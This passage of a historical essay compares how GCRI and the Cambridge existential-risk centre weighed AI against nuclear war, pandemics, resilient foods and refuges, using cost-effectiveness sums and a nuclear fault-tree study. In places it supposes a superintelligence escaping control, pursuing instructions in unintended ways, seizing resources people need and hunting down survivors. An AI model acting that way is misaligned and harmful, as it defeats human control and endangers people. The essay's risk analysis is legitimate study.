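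He had a rough idea of which risks were largest. For the next twelve months he named nuclear war and pandemics, and for the next 50 to 100 years he added a mix of environmental and technological risks. But he did not think this list should decide where the effort went.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a million dollars would halve a 0.01% risk, reducing it by 0.005 percentage points. The same money might remove only a thousandth of a 1% risk, or 0.001 points. The first risk is a hundred times smaller, but spending on it does five times as much good.

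Supporters of an AI-first priority had no reason to disagree, because their argument from neglectedness also depended on what an extra million dollars would achieve. The asteroid example is also limited because it concerns people whose skills are hard to transfer. An astronomer may be able to do little about AI or pandemics, but a donor can fund work on any of these risks.

Later work on disaster preparation shows that an action can look worthwhile even when the risk it addresses is not the most important one. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues compared AI safety with preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. They were 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on these preparations would be more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. They still thought AI safety was more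 important overall and should receive more money in total.

People who rank actions also have a reason to consider all the risks, because an action that reduces one risk can increase another. Baum and colleagues gave the example of nuclear power, which lowers greenhouse gas emissions but can contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. A group that worked only on climate change could easily overlook the effect on weapons.

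### Precautions against many disasters

Baum gave GiveWell a list in October 2013 of precautions that would protect against a wide range of catastrophes:

- larger grain stores
- bunkers
- space colonies
- political transparency
- altruism that does not favour people in one's own country
- goodwill between nations
- energy conservation, both to limit climate change and to reduce competition among nations
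- more self-sufficient local communities

Space colonies stand out because of their cost. According to GiveWell's notes, the general consensus was that grain stores and bunkers on Earth would probably be more cost-effective for at least several decades, and possibly for hundreds of millions of years.

Baum also thought governments would be more willing to take such precautions if people could justify them as protection against smaller, more common disasters, such as hurricanes and droughts. A legislature that would never vote for a nuclear winter reserve might vote for one for drought, and the public would benefit from it even without a global catastrophe. In 2013, research on the goals of a future superintelligence had no comparable everyday use.

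But a reserve large enough for a drought may be much too small for a global catastrophe. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) considered a nuclear war between the United States and Russia that put enough smoke into the atmosphere to block the sun for five to ten years. The world keeps about half a year's food in storage. They cited an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would be dead after five years without sunlight. Storing enough food for everyone would be very expensive and would take too long to help in a disaster that came soon. If governments built up the stores quickly, millions more people would be malnourished in the meantime.

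Denkenberger and colleagues instead proposed research on foods that need little or no sunlight, including mushrooms, seaweed and bacteria that feed on natural gas. Baum had called this approach especially promising in 2015. These foods would still help after several kinds of disaster, since a volcanic eruption or an asteroid could also darken the sky. But a government could not justify most of this work as ordinary drought relief, so the approach loses some of the political advantage.

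### What refuges can do, and what they cannot

Beckstead used "refuge" to mean a place built to survive a global catastrophe and help with the recovery. He quoted Jason Matheny, who reported the economist Robin Hanson's argument that a permanently occupied refuge with as few as 100 people would greatly improve humanity's chances of surviving a range of disasters. Their descendants might take thousands of years to repopulate the planet, but Matheny considered this a small setback compared with extinction.

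Beckstead was less hopeful. He described building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilization recover when people outside could not do so alone. In many disasters at least one part of the bet fails. Earthquakes and hurricanes leave plenty of survivors outside. Climate change damages the environment for so long that the occupants would still face the damage when they came out. A runaway AI would probably have little trouble finding and killing them.

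The world also has some accidental refuges. Switzerland has enough shelter places for its whole population, with food for four and a half months. An American nuclear submarine carries more than 100 people and can stay underwater for over 90 days. More than 100 peoples live without modern technology and have little contact with outsiders who might infect them. Beckstead thought a purpose-built refuge might still offer useful isolation and coordination after a food crisis or social collapse, and that this deserved further study.

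His analysis gives people who would put AI first a good answer to part of Baum's list. Grain stores and bunkers may help against many risks, but the combined size of those risks matters more than their number. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median estimate for extinction from AI was nearly five times the estimates for nuclear war and natural pandemics combined, so a precaution that worked against both of those could still leave out most of the danger.

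The answer is less convincing when applied to goodwill between nations. Governments that trusted each other would have less reason to join the race for AI agents that Karnofsky had foreseen, so better relations could reduce the risk from AI as well as the risk of war. But nobody had shown how a small donation could improve those relations.

### Comparing the risks with poor estimates

Baum told GiveWell in 2013 that he knew of no credible estimate of the total probability of a global catastrophe in the next decade or two. The astronomer Martin Rees had given humanity a 50% chance of surviving the century, but Baum thought this figure depended on many poorly understood details. Asteroids were one of the few risks that scientists could measure with confidence, and the chance of a strike was low.

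Detailed research did not necessarily make the risks easier to rank. Baum, Tony Barrett and Kelly Hostetler had assessed the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and their estimates for a single year ranged over several orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knew how leaders would respond to a false alarm. For example, a constant annual chance of 0.01% would mean about a 1% chance of at least one war in a century, while a constant annual chance of 1% would mean about a 63% chance. Where nuclear war belonged on a list of risks would depend heavily on which estimate was used.

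Baum (2013) announced late that year that GCRI was shifting towards work that compared and connected the risks, including research on responses that would affect several of them. According to GiveWell's notes, he thought it was not yet clear whether more cross-cutting research would be worthwhile, but that people should try it and find out.

There are two reasons to doubt that a comparison would be useful. If careful work on nuclear war left such a wide range, similar work on AI would probably leave a wider one, because nobody had built a superintelligence or come close to an accident with one. A comparison is also useful only if its result could change what somebody does, so a donor who would fund AI research whatever the study found should not pay for it.

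An AI-first supporter could add that a broad agenda spreads too few people over too many subjects. Someone who understands nuclear command systems may know little about machine learning or virology. GCRI had a single full-time employee in early 2015, and Baum said its biggest mistake had been getting caught up in an unfocused mix of projects. But his remedy was to compare the risks more systematically, not to choose one. A narrow mission did not guarantee focus either, as the Singularity Institute's diet and nutrition panel had shown.

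### Food reserves or AI research?

The invented donor again has $1 million, and successful AI research would again remove a tenth of a 5% extinction risk, or 0.5 percentage points. This time, however, the research might achieve nothing. The donor could instead buy food reserves. If nuclear war and other disasters that would ruin harvests carry a combined extinction risk of 1.2%, and $1 million of reserves would remove 1% of it, the reserves would reduce extinction risk by 1.2% × 0.01 = 0.012 percentage points.

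If the AI research has a probability p of succeeding, its expected gain is 0.5 × p. It beats the food reserves when 0.5 × p is greater than 0.012, which means that p must be greater than 0.024, or 2.4%. Changing the assumptions moves this threshold:

| Assumptions | Chance of success the AI research needs |
|---|---|
| As above | More than 2.4% |
| The AI risk is 1%, not 5% | More than 12% |
| The reserves remove 10% of the other risks, not 1% | More than 24% |
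| The reserves remove 0.01% of the other risks, not 1% | More than 0.024% |

With a threshold of 2.4%, someone who gave the research a one in five chance of success would expect it to do about eight times as much good as the food. Someone who gave it a one in a thousand chance would expect the food to do 24 times as much good as the research. They could disagree this much even if they agreed exactly about how dangerous AI is. Their estimates of success differ by a factor of 200, while lowering the assumed risk from 5% to 1% changes the result only by a factor of five.

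If the AI risk were below 0.12%, the food would be the better purchase even if the research were certain to succeed. But neither Baum nor Karnofsky relied on a figure that low, so they disagreed with the AI-first camp much more about tractability than about the size of the risk.

The test is harder to pass if the work might backfire, as Karnofsky worried. If a bad outcome would add as much risk as a good one would remove, the chance of success would have to exceed the chance of backfiring by 2.4 percentage points. A project with a 10% chance of success and a 9% chance of backfiring would be a worse choice than the food reserves.

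The food side of the calculation is just as uncertain. At an assumed price of $250 a tonne, $1 million buys 4,000 tonnes of grain, enough to keep about 20,000 people alive for a year at a little over half a kilogram each a day. This would make almost no difference to a famine that threatened billions. It might matter more if the aim was only to keep a few isolated communities alive, but that would also depend on whether they would have survived anyway.

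We can use the same numbers to estimate when Baum's comparative research would be worth paying for. Suppose the donor thinks it equally likely that AI research has a 10% chance of success or no chance. The average is 5%, so the research has an expected gain of 0.025 points and the donor should choose it over the food. Now suppose a study could reveal which estimate is right. Half the time the donor would fund AI research and gain 0.05 points, and half the time the donor would buy food and gain 0.012 points, for an average of 0.031. If gains rise in proportion to spending, the study is worth up to about a fifth of the budget. This is a strong argument for comparing risks if such a study is possible, but it might be impossible to learn whether AI research can succeed without first paying somebody to try it.

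Denkenberger and colleagues attempted a comparison like this with a computer model that drew thousands of combinations of plausible inputs. One version, based on a survey of catastrophic risk researchers, gave about 85% confidence that money for resilient foods would do more good than money for AI safety, even after the foods had received $100 million. For the first dollars, the figure was close to 99%. The input ranges were extremely wide. The annual chance of nuclear war ran from 0.006% to 2%, and the share of the war's long-term harm that planning and research would prevent ran from 3% to 90%. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledged that they were associated with research on resilient foods, although two of the four had also published on AI safety. They also acknowledged that errors in the model itself could be very large.

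Their result also applies to 2022, when people who worked on existential risk already treated AI safety as a top priority. Ten years earlier, the field was tiny, and a donor's first million could have made a much bigger difference if anyone knew how to use it.

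## How did the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute treat AI?

GCRI's founders thought AI could cause human extinction, but before 2014 they spent most of their effort on other dangers. Their most detailed study was about nuclear war, and their largest grant was for emerging technologies in general. In October 2013 Baum reviewed a book that treated AI as the greatest threat. He accepted much of its argument but left open whether AI was the greatest threat. By 2019 AI had become the institute's largest focus, partly because funders asked for it.

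### Why Baum and Barrett started something new

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett met in 2010 at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional society for people who study risks of every kind. Baum was co-chairing two sessions on global catastrophic risk. Both men wanted to make a career of the subject, so they compared the organizations already working on it. Baum recalled that many groups studied some part of the field, but none studied the whole field and connected its parts.

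Baum and Barrett founded GCRI both to study all the risks and to use the methods of their profession, risk analysis. Asked in 2015 why he had not joined an existing institute, Baum said that he and Barrett had seen none that could do rigorous risk analysis across all the risks. The Future of Humanity Institute already studied existential risks in general, but he described it as more philosophical than GCRI. He described MIRI as focused on technical AI research, which GCRI did not do.

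Barrett summed up risk analysis as a few standard questions: what could go wrong, how likely it is, what people can do about it, and what the tradeoffs are. He had asked them about energy and the environment, and then about terrorist attacks with weapons of mass effect. He hoped GCRI would use them to compare the major risks and find out where more research would do the most good. So the founders thought nobody had yet done the work needed to choose among the risks, not that every risk deserved equal attention.

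Baum had also worked on AI before he met Barrett. His *Curriculum Vitae* (Baum, 2025) lists a December 2009 talk called "Artificial intelligence and risk: What should we believe?" In January 2011 he gave a talk in a Brooklyn bar series called "Aliens could take over the world, but robots are more likely to". By 2013 he was an unpaid research adviser to MIRI, which put AI first, although the institute he ran did not.

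### What the institute worked on before 2014

Baum's list of major grants has three for GCRI from these years, totaling $67,058. A donor called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens gave $8,400 for no stated purpose. The Skoll Global Threats Fund paid $8,658 for a survey of research services in the social science of climate change. The US Department of Homeland Security provided the remaining $50,000 in 2013 and 2014 for a project called "Analyzing Current and Future Catastrophic Risks from Emerging-Threat Technologies", which Baum and Barrett worked on with Jun Zhuang.

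That title could cover AI, but neither it nor Baum's description of the project suggests that AI was the main subject. When a reader asked Baum in 2015 about synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, he said the Homeland Security project was modelling that risk and ways to reduce it. The department had paid for an extension by then, so the emphasis may have changed since 2013. The department also had a reason to be receptive, since one of Baum's colleagues had championed global catastrophic risk there for a time before retiring, according to GiveWell's notes.

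The publications were just as varied. Baum wrote or co-wrote six journal articles from 2013, none of them about AI. Their subjects are inadvertent nuclear war, the double catastrophe of geoengineering and social collapse, recovery after a disaster, the ethics of bioengineering, radio messages to extraterrestrials, and the teaching of astrobiology. Some came from Baum's other interests rather than from any plan for GCRI. They fit his later complaint that the institute had let itself be drawn into an unfocused mix of projects.

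GCRI also ran services for others in the field, and AI was a regular but small part of them. Baum (2013) reported in the *August 2013 Newsletter* that the institute's directory listed 130 organizations. Its news summary for July covered AI along with a CIA geoengineering project, tension between the United States and Russia, new strains of disease and antibiotic resistance. Between late July and late September, the institute hosted online lectures on AI, household computing, ethics, emergency food, the law of geoengineering and space colonization.

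### The nuclear war study

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, was the work closest to the founders' original plan. It used "inadvertent war" to mean a war in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in what it believes is a counterattack. This differs from a deliberate first strike and from an accident in which a missile goes off without an order. Past false alarms had come from weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip, and a training tape loaded at the wrong time.

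The institute used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out how a nuclear power plant might fail. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards to everything that could cause it, joining causes with OR if any one of them would be enough and with AND if all of them are needed.

In the American warning system, the first sign of a missile leads operators to investigate. If a second kind of sensor confirms it, officers hold a higher-level conference to assess the threat. If they have high confidence that the attack is real, they brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the Russian system works in roughly the same way. A false alarm causes a war only if it passes every stage, so the stages are joined by AND. Different kinds of false alarm are joined by OR, and their rates are added together:

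annual rate of war = sum, over each kind of alarm, of (alarms per year × chance of passing each remaining stage)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious false alarm occurs once every two years, that officers pass one in ten to the president, and that the president would launch in one in ten of those cases. The rate is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 wars per year, or one every 200 years on average. At a constant rate of x wars per year, the chance of at least one war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

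Some of the inputs came from records of the American warning system, which produced between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year from 1977 to 1983. It had two higher-level alarms in each of three years and none in the other four. Barrett and colleagues took one crisis between the two countries every 50 years as the most likely rate, because the Cuban Missile Crisis was the only clear example. They assumed that a crisis would last between 13 and 30 days, and that a warning from either satellites or radar might be enough to justify a launch during a crisis, while both would be needed in calmer times.

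No leader has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so there are no past cases from which to calculate how often it happens. Barrett and colleagues instead began by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adjusted for the number of alarms that had not led to a launch. With this method, the average estimate after n harmless alarms is 1/(n + 2), or about 8% after ten. When n is small, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that some of their inputs were probably too high, but they also thought the model might understate the total risk because it left out many ways the system could fail.

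A computer then drew 10,000 combinations of plausible inputs. These are the results in the preprint of June 2013, for the chance of inadvertent war in a single year:

| | If leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | If they would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Middle 90% of estimates | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first case, the top of the range is 350 times the bottom. At a constant 7% a year, the chance of 40 years without a war would be only about 5%, so the absence of war is some evidence against the highest estimates. It does little to narrow the rest of the range, because at 2% a year the chance is about 45%.

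The study was more useful for comparing remedies. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median estimate fell from 0.9% a year to 0.3%, because leaders would have more time to find out that an alarm was false. It fell to 0.5% if only one country did so, or if both countries secretly lowered their alert level half of the time. GCRI (2020) added in a summary of the paper that nobody should recommend either step without checking its effect on the risk of deliberate war.

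Under the model's assumptions, about half of the risk came from crises, which take up a little over half a day a year on average. Nuclear terrorism, which might be mistaken for an attack by the other country, contributed much less to the modeled risk than ordinary false alarms did.

Barrett and colleagues wanted an annual probability partly so that people could compare nuclear war with pandemics and asteroids. Comparing it with AI is harder because the study did not estimate how likely an inadvertent nuclear war was to end humanity. At the study's median of 0.9% a year, the chance of such a war between 2013 and 2100 is about 54%. This is already higher than the 30% that participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave for all nuclear wars that would kill at least a million people. About one in eleven inadvertent wars would have to cause extinction for this risk alone to match the survey's 5% for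 extinction by AI. At the bottom of the study's range, the chance of a war by 2100 is under 2%, so inadvertent war could not match AI even if it always caused extinction. The ranking therefore depends on what happens after a nuclear war as well as how likely one is, and Baum was less confident of recovery than Shulman or Bostrom were.

Baum disliked quoting a single figure from the results because he worried people would remember it and forget the uncertainty. He gave Barrett most of the credit for the work.

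### A survey and a lecture on AI

Nobody could have built the same kind of model for superintelligence in 2013, because there was no equivalent of the seven years of false alarm records. Risk analysts had to ask experts what they expected.

Before GCRI existed, Baum worked on a survey of people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can think across many subjects as people do. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the results. The survey is evidence of Baum's own interest in AI rather than of the institute's priorities.

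According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent among 21 gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. To pass the test, a machine must converse well enough that people cannot tell it from a human. Respondents changed their dates by only a few years when asked to imagine an extra $100 billion in funding, although a typing error made this $1 billion on some forms. They disagreed about whether a machine would first pass the test, do the work of a third-grade pupil, or produce science worthy of a Nobel Prize, but agreed that superhuman AI would not come before these milestones.

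The respondents had chosen to attend a conference about building general AI, then a small specialty within the field, and were probably more hopeful about it than other computer scientists. The survey is therefore weak evidence about dates. It is better evidence of disagreement, because people with so much in common might have been expected to agree. Baum drew the same conclusion four years later.

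GCRI's clearest contribution on AI before the book review was an online lecture on 25 July 2013 by Miles Brundage, a doctoral student at Arizona State University who studied the social side of science and technology. He started from warnings about AGI by MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and asked what a citizen, policymaker or scholar without technical training could do about them.

The announcement by GCRI (2013) described four ideas that Brundage planned to use. One was "boundary work", the way scientists separate their own research from futurists' speculation to protect their credibility, which can also distance them from the possible harms of their field. Another was "visioneering", the promotion of a speculative future by people who are trying to bring it about, as Ray Kurzweil had done for AGI. The other two were judging future technologies by whether they are plausible when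 nobody can say how probable they are, and "responsible innovation", the study of how the public and policymakers can influence research for the better.

The concept of boundary work gives readers a reason to discount AI researchers who dismissed the danger, since they had reputations to protect, and visioneering gives them a reason to discount people who were excited about superintelligence. Neither concept can establish whether the danger is real. The lecture was more useful in showing that people who studied institutions and politics, as GCRI's staff did, could study AI. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had thought of safety mainly as a technical problem that a small team might solve.

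### Does AI "trump" the other risks?

Baum gave his fullest answer on 11 October 2013, in a review of James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, published under the same title on Scientific American's blog network. Barrat, a documentary maker, had interviewed leading AI researchers for the book. Baum opened with climate change, nuclear weapons, biotechnology and nanotechnology, then noted that some people thought AI outweighed them all. He disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his own research, and that he advised MIRI.

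He accepted more of the AI-first case than GCRI's list of projects suggests. He agreed that humans dominate other species largely because of their intelligence, and that machines might take this advantage away. He thought a superintelligence might solve every problem or kill everyone, depending on its design, and that extinction or some other terrible outcome was more likely. Like Yudkowsky, he expected a machine to follow its instructions in ways its makers never intended. If people told it to win at chess, it might turn the galaxy into a computer for working out moves. He also accepted that dangerous AI is easier to build than safe AI and so is likely to come first, and that nobody could defeat a superintelligence once it was out of control.

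He then compared AI with climate change. The worst effects of warming would take centuries, he wrote, while transformative AI might arrive within a few decades or even ten years. It could make climate change irrelevant, and in this respect he wrote that AI "can indeed trump issues like climate change".

This was a claim about what would happen if such an AI arrived. Whether AI should receive the next million dollars also depends on how likely the arrival is and whether anyone can make it safer. Baum was much less sure about the likelihood. Most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover, and his own survey had found that even AGI specialists disagreed about what would happen and when. Barrat was convinced that trouble was coming, but Baum wrote that he was "not so sure" and that AI might turn out to be less transformative than Barrat expected, or more so.

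Baum compared AI research to climate science in the 1970s and 1980s, when only a few researchers were worried but the trends were already visible. The main trend he offered for AI was Moore's law, by which the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. The comparison is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses AI risk because it is rarely in the news, but it is weaker as a forecast. Climate scientists could measure carbon dioxide and had a theory of how much warming it would cause, but nobody had a theory of how much computing power would produce a superintelligence, and Baum did not claim that anyone did.

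He still concluded firmly that AI should get much more attention than it did. He rated a major AI event as "much more probable" than a major asteroid impact, and NASA and others already gave asteroids serious attention. This is the argument from neglectedness, but asteroids set a low bar for comparison, since he had told GiveWell nine days earlier that the risk from them was known to be low. He never compares AI in the review with nuclear weapons or pandemics, which he named in 2015 as probably the two largest near-term dangers. He ends the review by calling AI a subject that "might (or might not) be the defining issue for humanity".

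Baum thought that AI deserved far more attention than it received, and that nobody knew whether it outranked every other risk. His ties to MIRI make his view more informative than a stranger's would be. He had friends who ranked AI first, and he understood their reasoning, but he did not endorse their ranking.

Baum also disagreed with them about remedies. He complained that Barrat had given only about half a chapter to what anyone could do. He thought research on safe AI was important but looked like a massive challenge. The alternative was to stop people from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky considered it close to impossible to persuade every country to give up a technology. Baum thought people could redirect the economic and military pressures behind AI, because nobody has an interest in the destruction of humanity, and he suggested a ban on high-frequency trading as a possible first step.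 He did not explain how such a ban would reduce the risk of superintelligence, and a common interest in survival has not always been enough to stop an arms race. But if he was right that politics could help, GCRI could do useful work on AI without doing mathematics.

### What cannot be ruled out

In GCRI's newsletter that same week, Baum (2013) gave a more general rule, that a global catastrophe remained a risk unless people could strictly rule it out. He gave the example of US Treasury bonds, which investors had long treated as risk-free until a divided government made default imaginable. He also described an incident on 3 September 2013, when Russian radar picked up an Israeli missile test that might have been mistaken for an attack on Syria. He suggested that the biggest failure of imagination might be to dismiss whole classes of risk, such as those from speculative new technologies, and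 cited Barrat's book on AI as evidence.

The nuclear study had treated launches similarly, not counting an event as impossible just because it had never happened. This rule is a good reason to put AI on a list of risks, but it doesn't help rank them, because many disasters are hard to rule out. Baum had published papers on whether contact with extraterrestrials might harm humanity, for example. In the review, he said that an AI takeover was much more likely than an alien invasion, a judgment of probability that goes beyond the rule. Readers of the newsletter were also asked to consider what was likely as well as what they could not rule out.

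When Baum told GiveWell on 2 October that the Department of Defense might find AI risk too speculative, he was warning of an obstacle to a proposal he was hopeful about, not dismissing the risk himself. He thought that persuading DARPA, the department's research agency, to build safety into its robotics programs could do a great deal of good, because DARPA played a very large role in AI research. He saw a reasonable chance of success, because the department regularly ran programs that could cause bad accidents and wanted to prevent them.

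He also used the word "speculative" in the newsletter, where he urged people to take such technologies seriously. But he thought it would be harder to convince people of speculative risks, and this mattered to an institute that judged its research by whether decision-makers used it. In 2015 he was proudest of GCRI's contacts with officials and diplomats, especially on nuclear weapons. The United Nations had negotiators whose job was to discuss nuclear risk, but in 2013 hardly anyone had that job for superintelligence.

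### How AI became the largest focus

The grants in Baum's list show how far the balance between AI and other risks later shifted. The list covers only major items, and in the table, each grant counts toward the year it began.

| Years | Grants to GCRI | Share for projects with AI in their title or subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2013 | $67,058 | None |
| 2014–2016 | $293,000 | $100,000 |
| 2017–2019 | $600,000 | $575,000 |
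| 2020–2022 | $797,000 | $400,000 |

The first AI grant came in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, through a program funded by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. It paid Baum and Barrett to evaluate safe ways of developing superintelligence. Two years later they published a model of the pathways by which a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe, applying to AI the approach they had earlier used for nuclear war. Every other AI grant in the table came from the Gordon R. Irlam Charitable Foundation. Most of the remaining money after 2019 came from Jaan Tallinn, an old supporter of the Singularity Institute, and the list gives no topic for it.

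In its plans for 2019, GCRI said AI was its largest focus because many funders had asked for it specifically and because there were many good opportunities. Few people were working on the social and political side of AI, where GCRI's staff had experience from other risks. They had found research on climate change especially useful.

In the same plans, GCRI called the comparison of risks "the conceptual heart of GCRI" and reported that this work had never received significant funding. Donors almost always paid for work on a particular risk and showed little interest in finding out which risks mattered most. Baum thought this was a mistake. GCRI's turn to AI is poor evidence that AI should be the top priority. The institute had not completed a comparison that ranked AI first, and it changed its focus partly because donors would fund work on AI.

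But acting on these opportunities was consistent with Baum's approach, because he had always wanted to rank actions instead of risks. By 2019, governments and companies had begun to want advice about AI. An institute with relevant skills and few competitors could reasonably take up that work without deciding that AI was more dangerous than nuclear war.

Attention had moved away from nanotechnology for reasons that seem even less related to the size of the risk. In the 2008 survey, nanotechnology weapons had tied with AI as the most likely cause of extinction. By 2019, so few people studied advanced nanotechnology that journals struggled to find reviewers for papers on it. The technology had kept advancing, and Baum guessed that the subject had simply fallen out of favour as people who worried about the future turned to other technologies, especially AI.

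GCRI has since moved to a new website and become smaller. Barrett left his post as director of research for a US government job but remains a senior adviser, as Baum announced in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*. On its *Artificial Intelligence* page, GCRI warns that future AI could be too capable for people to control, and says it works mainly on how people develop and govern AI. Its recent research includes a paper by Baum on whether large language models, the kind of AI behind modern chatbots, could take over the world.

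GCRI has kept its wide list of risks. Baum published four commentaries in April 2025, one about AI and the others about nuclear war scenarios in Ukraine, world peace and democratic participation. In its annual letter for 2024, GCRI reported its "smallest team ever" and named the war in Ukraine, tensions among nuclear-armed states, bird flu, climate change and AI as reasons to keep working. It also noted that experts had reacted to the spread of AI in very different ways.

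## Why did the Cambridge centre, prompted by worry about AI, take on a wider range of risks?

The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk began with a conversation about AI. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who supported the Singularity Institute, persuaded the philosopher Huw Price to take the danger seriously. Price then brought in the astronomer Martin Rees, who worried more about biotechnology. Their argument for studying AI applied equally well to other new technologies, so they could found a centre together without agreeing on which was most dangerous. Tallinn also wanted a respected university to support the argument about AI, but there is little evidence that the founders added the other risks for that reason.

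### The taxi ride

Tallinn became interested in AI risk through the Singularity Institute. In a talk that the Future of Life Institute published, probably from January 2015, he recalled finding Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008 and meeting him in California in March 2009. After they talked for four hours, Tallinn was convinced that Yudkowsky's main argument, that advanced AI would turn out badly by default, was strong enough to take seriously, even though the Institute was outside both industry and academia.

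In late August 2011, Tallinn spoke about AI at a Copenhagen conference run by FQXi, an institute that funds research on basic questions in physics. A blogger who heard the talk described it the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). Tallinn said he had no doubt that people would create a superior AI in the near future. The blogger expected it to take much longer, and did not see why the end of humanity should matter if a more intelligent species took over and nobody suffered in the transition. Tallinn heard this reaction often enough to prepare a reply. He would ask people whether they had children, because their children were part of humanity too.

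Price shared a taxi with Tallinn in Copenhagen that summer, probably during the same conference. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a *New York Times* essay, Price (2013) recalled asking Tallinn what he was working on. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases caused nearly a quarter of deaths in the United States at the time, so the risk he described was several times the 5% that participants in the 2008 Oxford survey gave for extinction by AI. But this was a remark in a taxi rather than a forecast, and Price later said that it described only Tallinn's pessimistic moments.

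The person impressed Price more than the estimate did. Price already knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone with a successful career in software. This was a good reason to look into the question but a weaker reason to trust the estimate, because experience building Skype does not help anyone predict when a superintelligence will arrive or what it will do.

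Price was about to become the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees. He thought he could help by bringing the two men and their circles together. Their proposed centre covered a wide range of risks from its first public appearance. The University of Cambridge announced it in November 2012, naming biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change and AI as possible threats to the species. A day later, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (Coghlan, 2012) added nuclear war to the list.

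### Why AI deserved attention

Three months before the announcement, *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?* (Price and Tallinn, 2012) compared AI to a suspicious package. Police send an expensive robot to inspect an abandoned parcel even though very few turn out to be bombs. Price and Tallinn thought AI deserved similar caution, and that nobody yet knew enough to say the danger was small.

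Price and Tallinn started from the fact that human intelligence fits inside a skull. Since evolution produced it, it is hard to argue that engineers never could. Human ability was staying roughly fixed, while Moore's law still held and computers were taking over one task after another, including chess, trivia games and financial trading. They wrote that a steeply rising curve and a horizontal line "seem destined to intersect".

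Progress in AI could level off before it reached human intelligence, and more computing power does not automatically produce more intelligence. Price and Tallinn acknowledged that nobody knew how far machines were from human intelligence, because nobody knew exactly how human thought differed from the machine learning of the day. They mentioned the middle of the century as a possible date for reaching it, based partly on a study by Sandberg and Bostrom of when people might be able to copy a human brain in software.

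Like Yudkowsky, they expected intelligent machines to be indifferent to people rather than hostile. Their example was gorillas, which are dying out mostly because people have changed their habitat, and rarely because anyone wishes them harm. Humans might be in the same position if machines controlled the environment.

Price answered several objections in his 2013 essay, including the complaint that nobody could say what intelligence was. He suggested looking at what it does, which is to let humans control their surroundings much better than other species can. The question is then whether machines could do this better still. An automated furniture factory that could never write philosophy or appreciate beauty could still be dangerous if it worked out how to increase production by seizing resources that people need to survive.

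Other critics pointed to AI's poor record. Price asked them how far up the evolutionary ladder they thought a machine could climb. If it could match a fish but not an early mammal, what had biology done in between that no machine could ever do? He had no idea what a plausible answer might be. This is a strong challenge to the belief that machines will never equal people. But in 2013 no machine could do everything a fish does, and a critic who merely expected machines to take centuries to equal people would not have to answer Price's question.

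Price ended up less worried than Tallinn had been in the taxi. He had not seen a strong case for such pessimism, but he also saw no compelling reason to be confident that humanity would fare reasonably well when superior machines arrived. He called this a "cause for concern" and stressed that he was no expert on AI.

### How little the argument requires

Tallinn compared precautions against AI to wearing a seat belt, which is worth doing even if a crash is unlikely and even though the belt might not help in one. Price added that seat belts occasionally make things worse. Wearing one is still a good choice because it takes almost no effort compared with the harm it might prevent.

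The same reasoning shows how small a risk needs to be before it is no longer worth studying. Suppose a research centre costs £1 million a year and we value a life at £1 million. The centre justifies its cost if it saves an average of one life a year. With seven billion people alive, it would do this by lowering the annual chance of extinction by one in seven billion. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction in a given year, the centre would only have to reduce that chance by one part in seven million.

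These numbers are invented, and they exclude future generations. Counting those people would strengthen the case for the centre. The numbers also depend on the assumption that research reduces the risk, which Karnofsky had doubted. But a very small chance of success is enough, provided that the chance of doing harm is smaller.

Price had much less to prove than the Singularity Institute. He only had to show that studying AI was better than ignoring it, not that it was the best use of another pound. An engineered plague with a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone would pass this test as easily as AI, and so would a small chance of extreme warming. In the essay, he accordingly described the centre's task as making good outcomes more likely for AI and for other technological risks.

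He applied the argument from neglectedness to new technologies as a group. He and his co-founders used "existential risks" to mean roughly catastrophes for the species that are "our fault", in the sense that human technology causes them. He left out asteroids and volcanoes because scientists had studied them comparatively well and they were probably less dangerous. The Cambridge centre therefore had a narrower mandate than GCRI, which was also willing to work on natural disasters.

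Disagreement among scientists gave Price another reason not to concentrate on AI. He had met many scholars who thought that these dangers were important and badly understudied, but they disagreed about which was the most urgent. One Cambridge zoologist was most afraid of designer bacteria and found the risk from AI comparatively far-fetched. The zoologist admitted to being no expert, and said that even experts in many fields predict little better than chance. If that is true of AI and biotechnology, there is little basis for choosing between them, and a centre that studied both would be less likely to miss the worse one.

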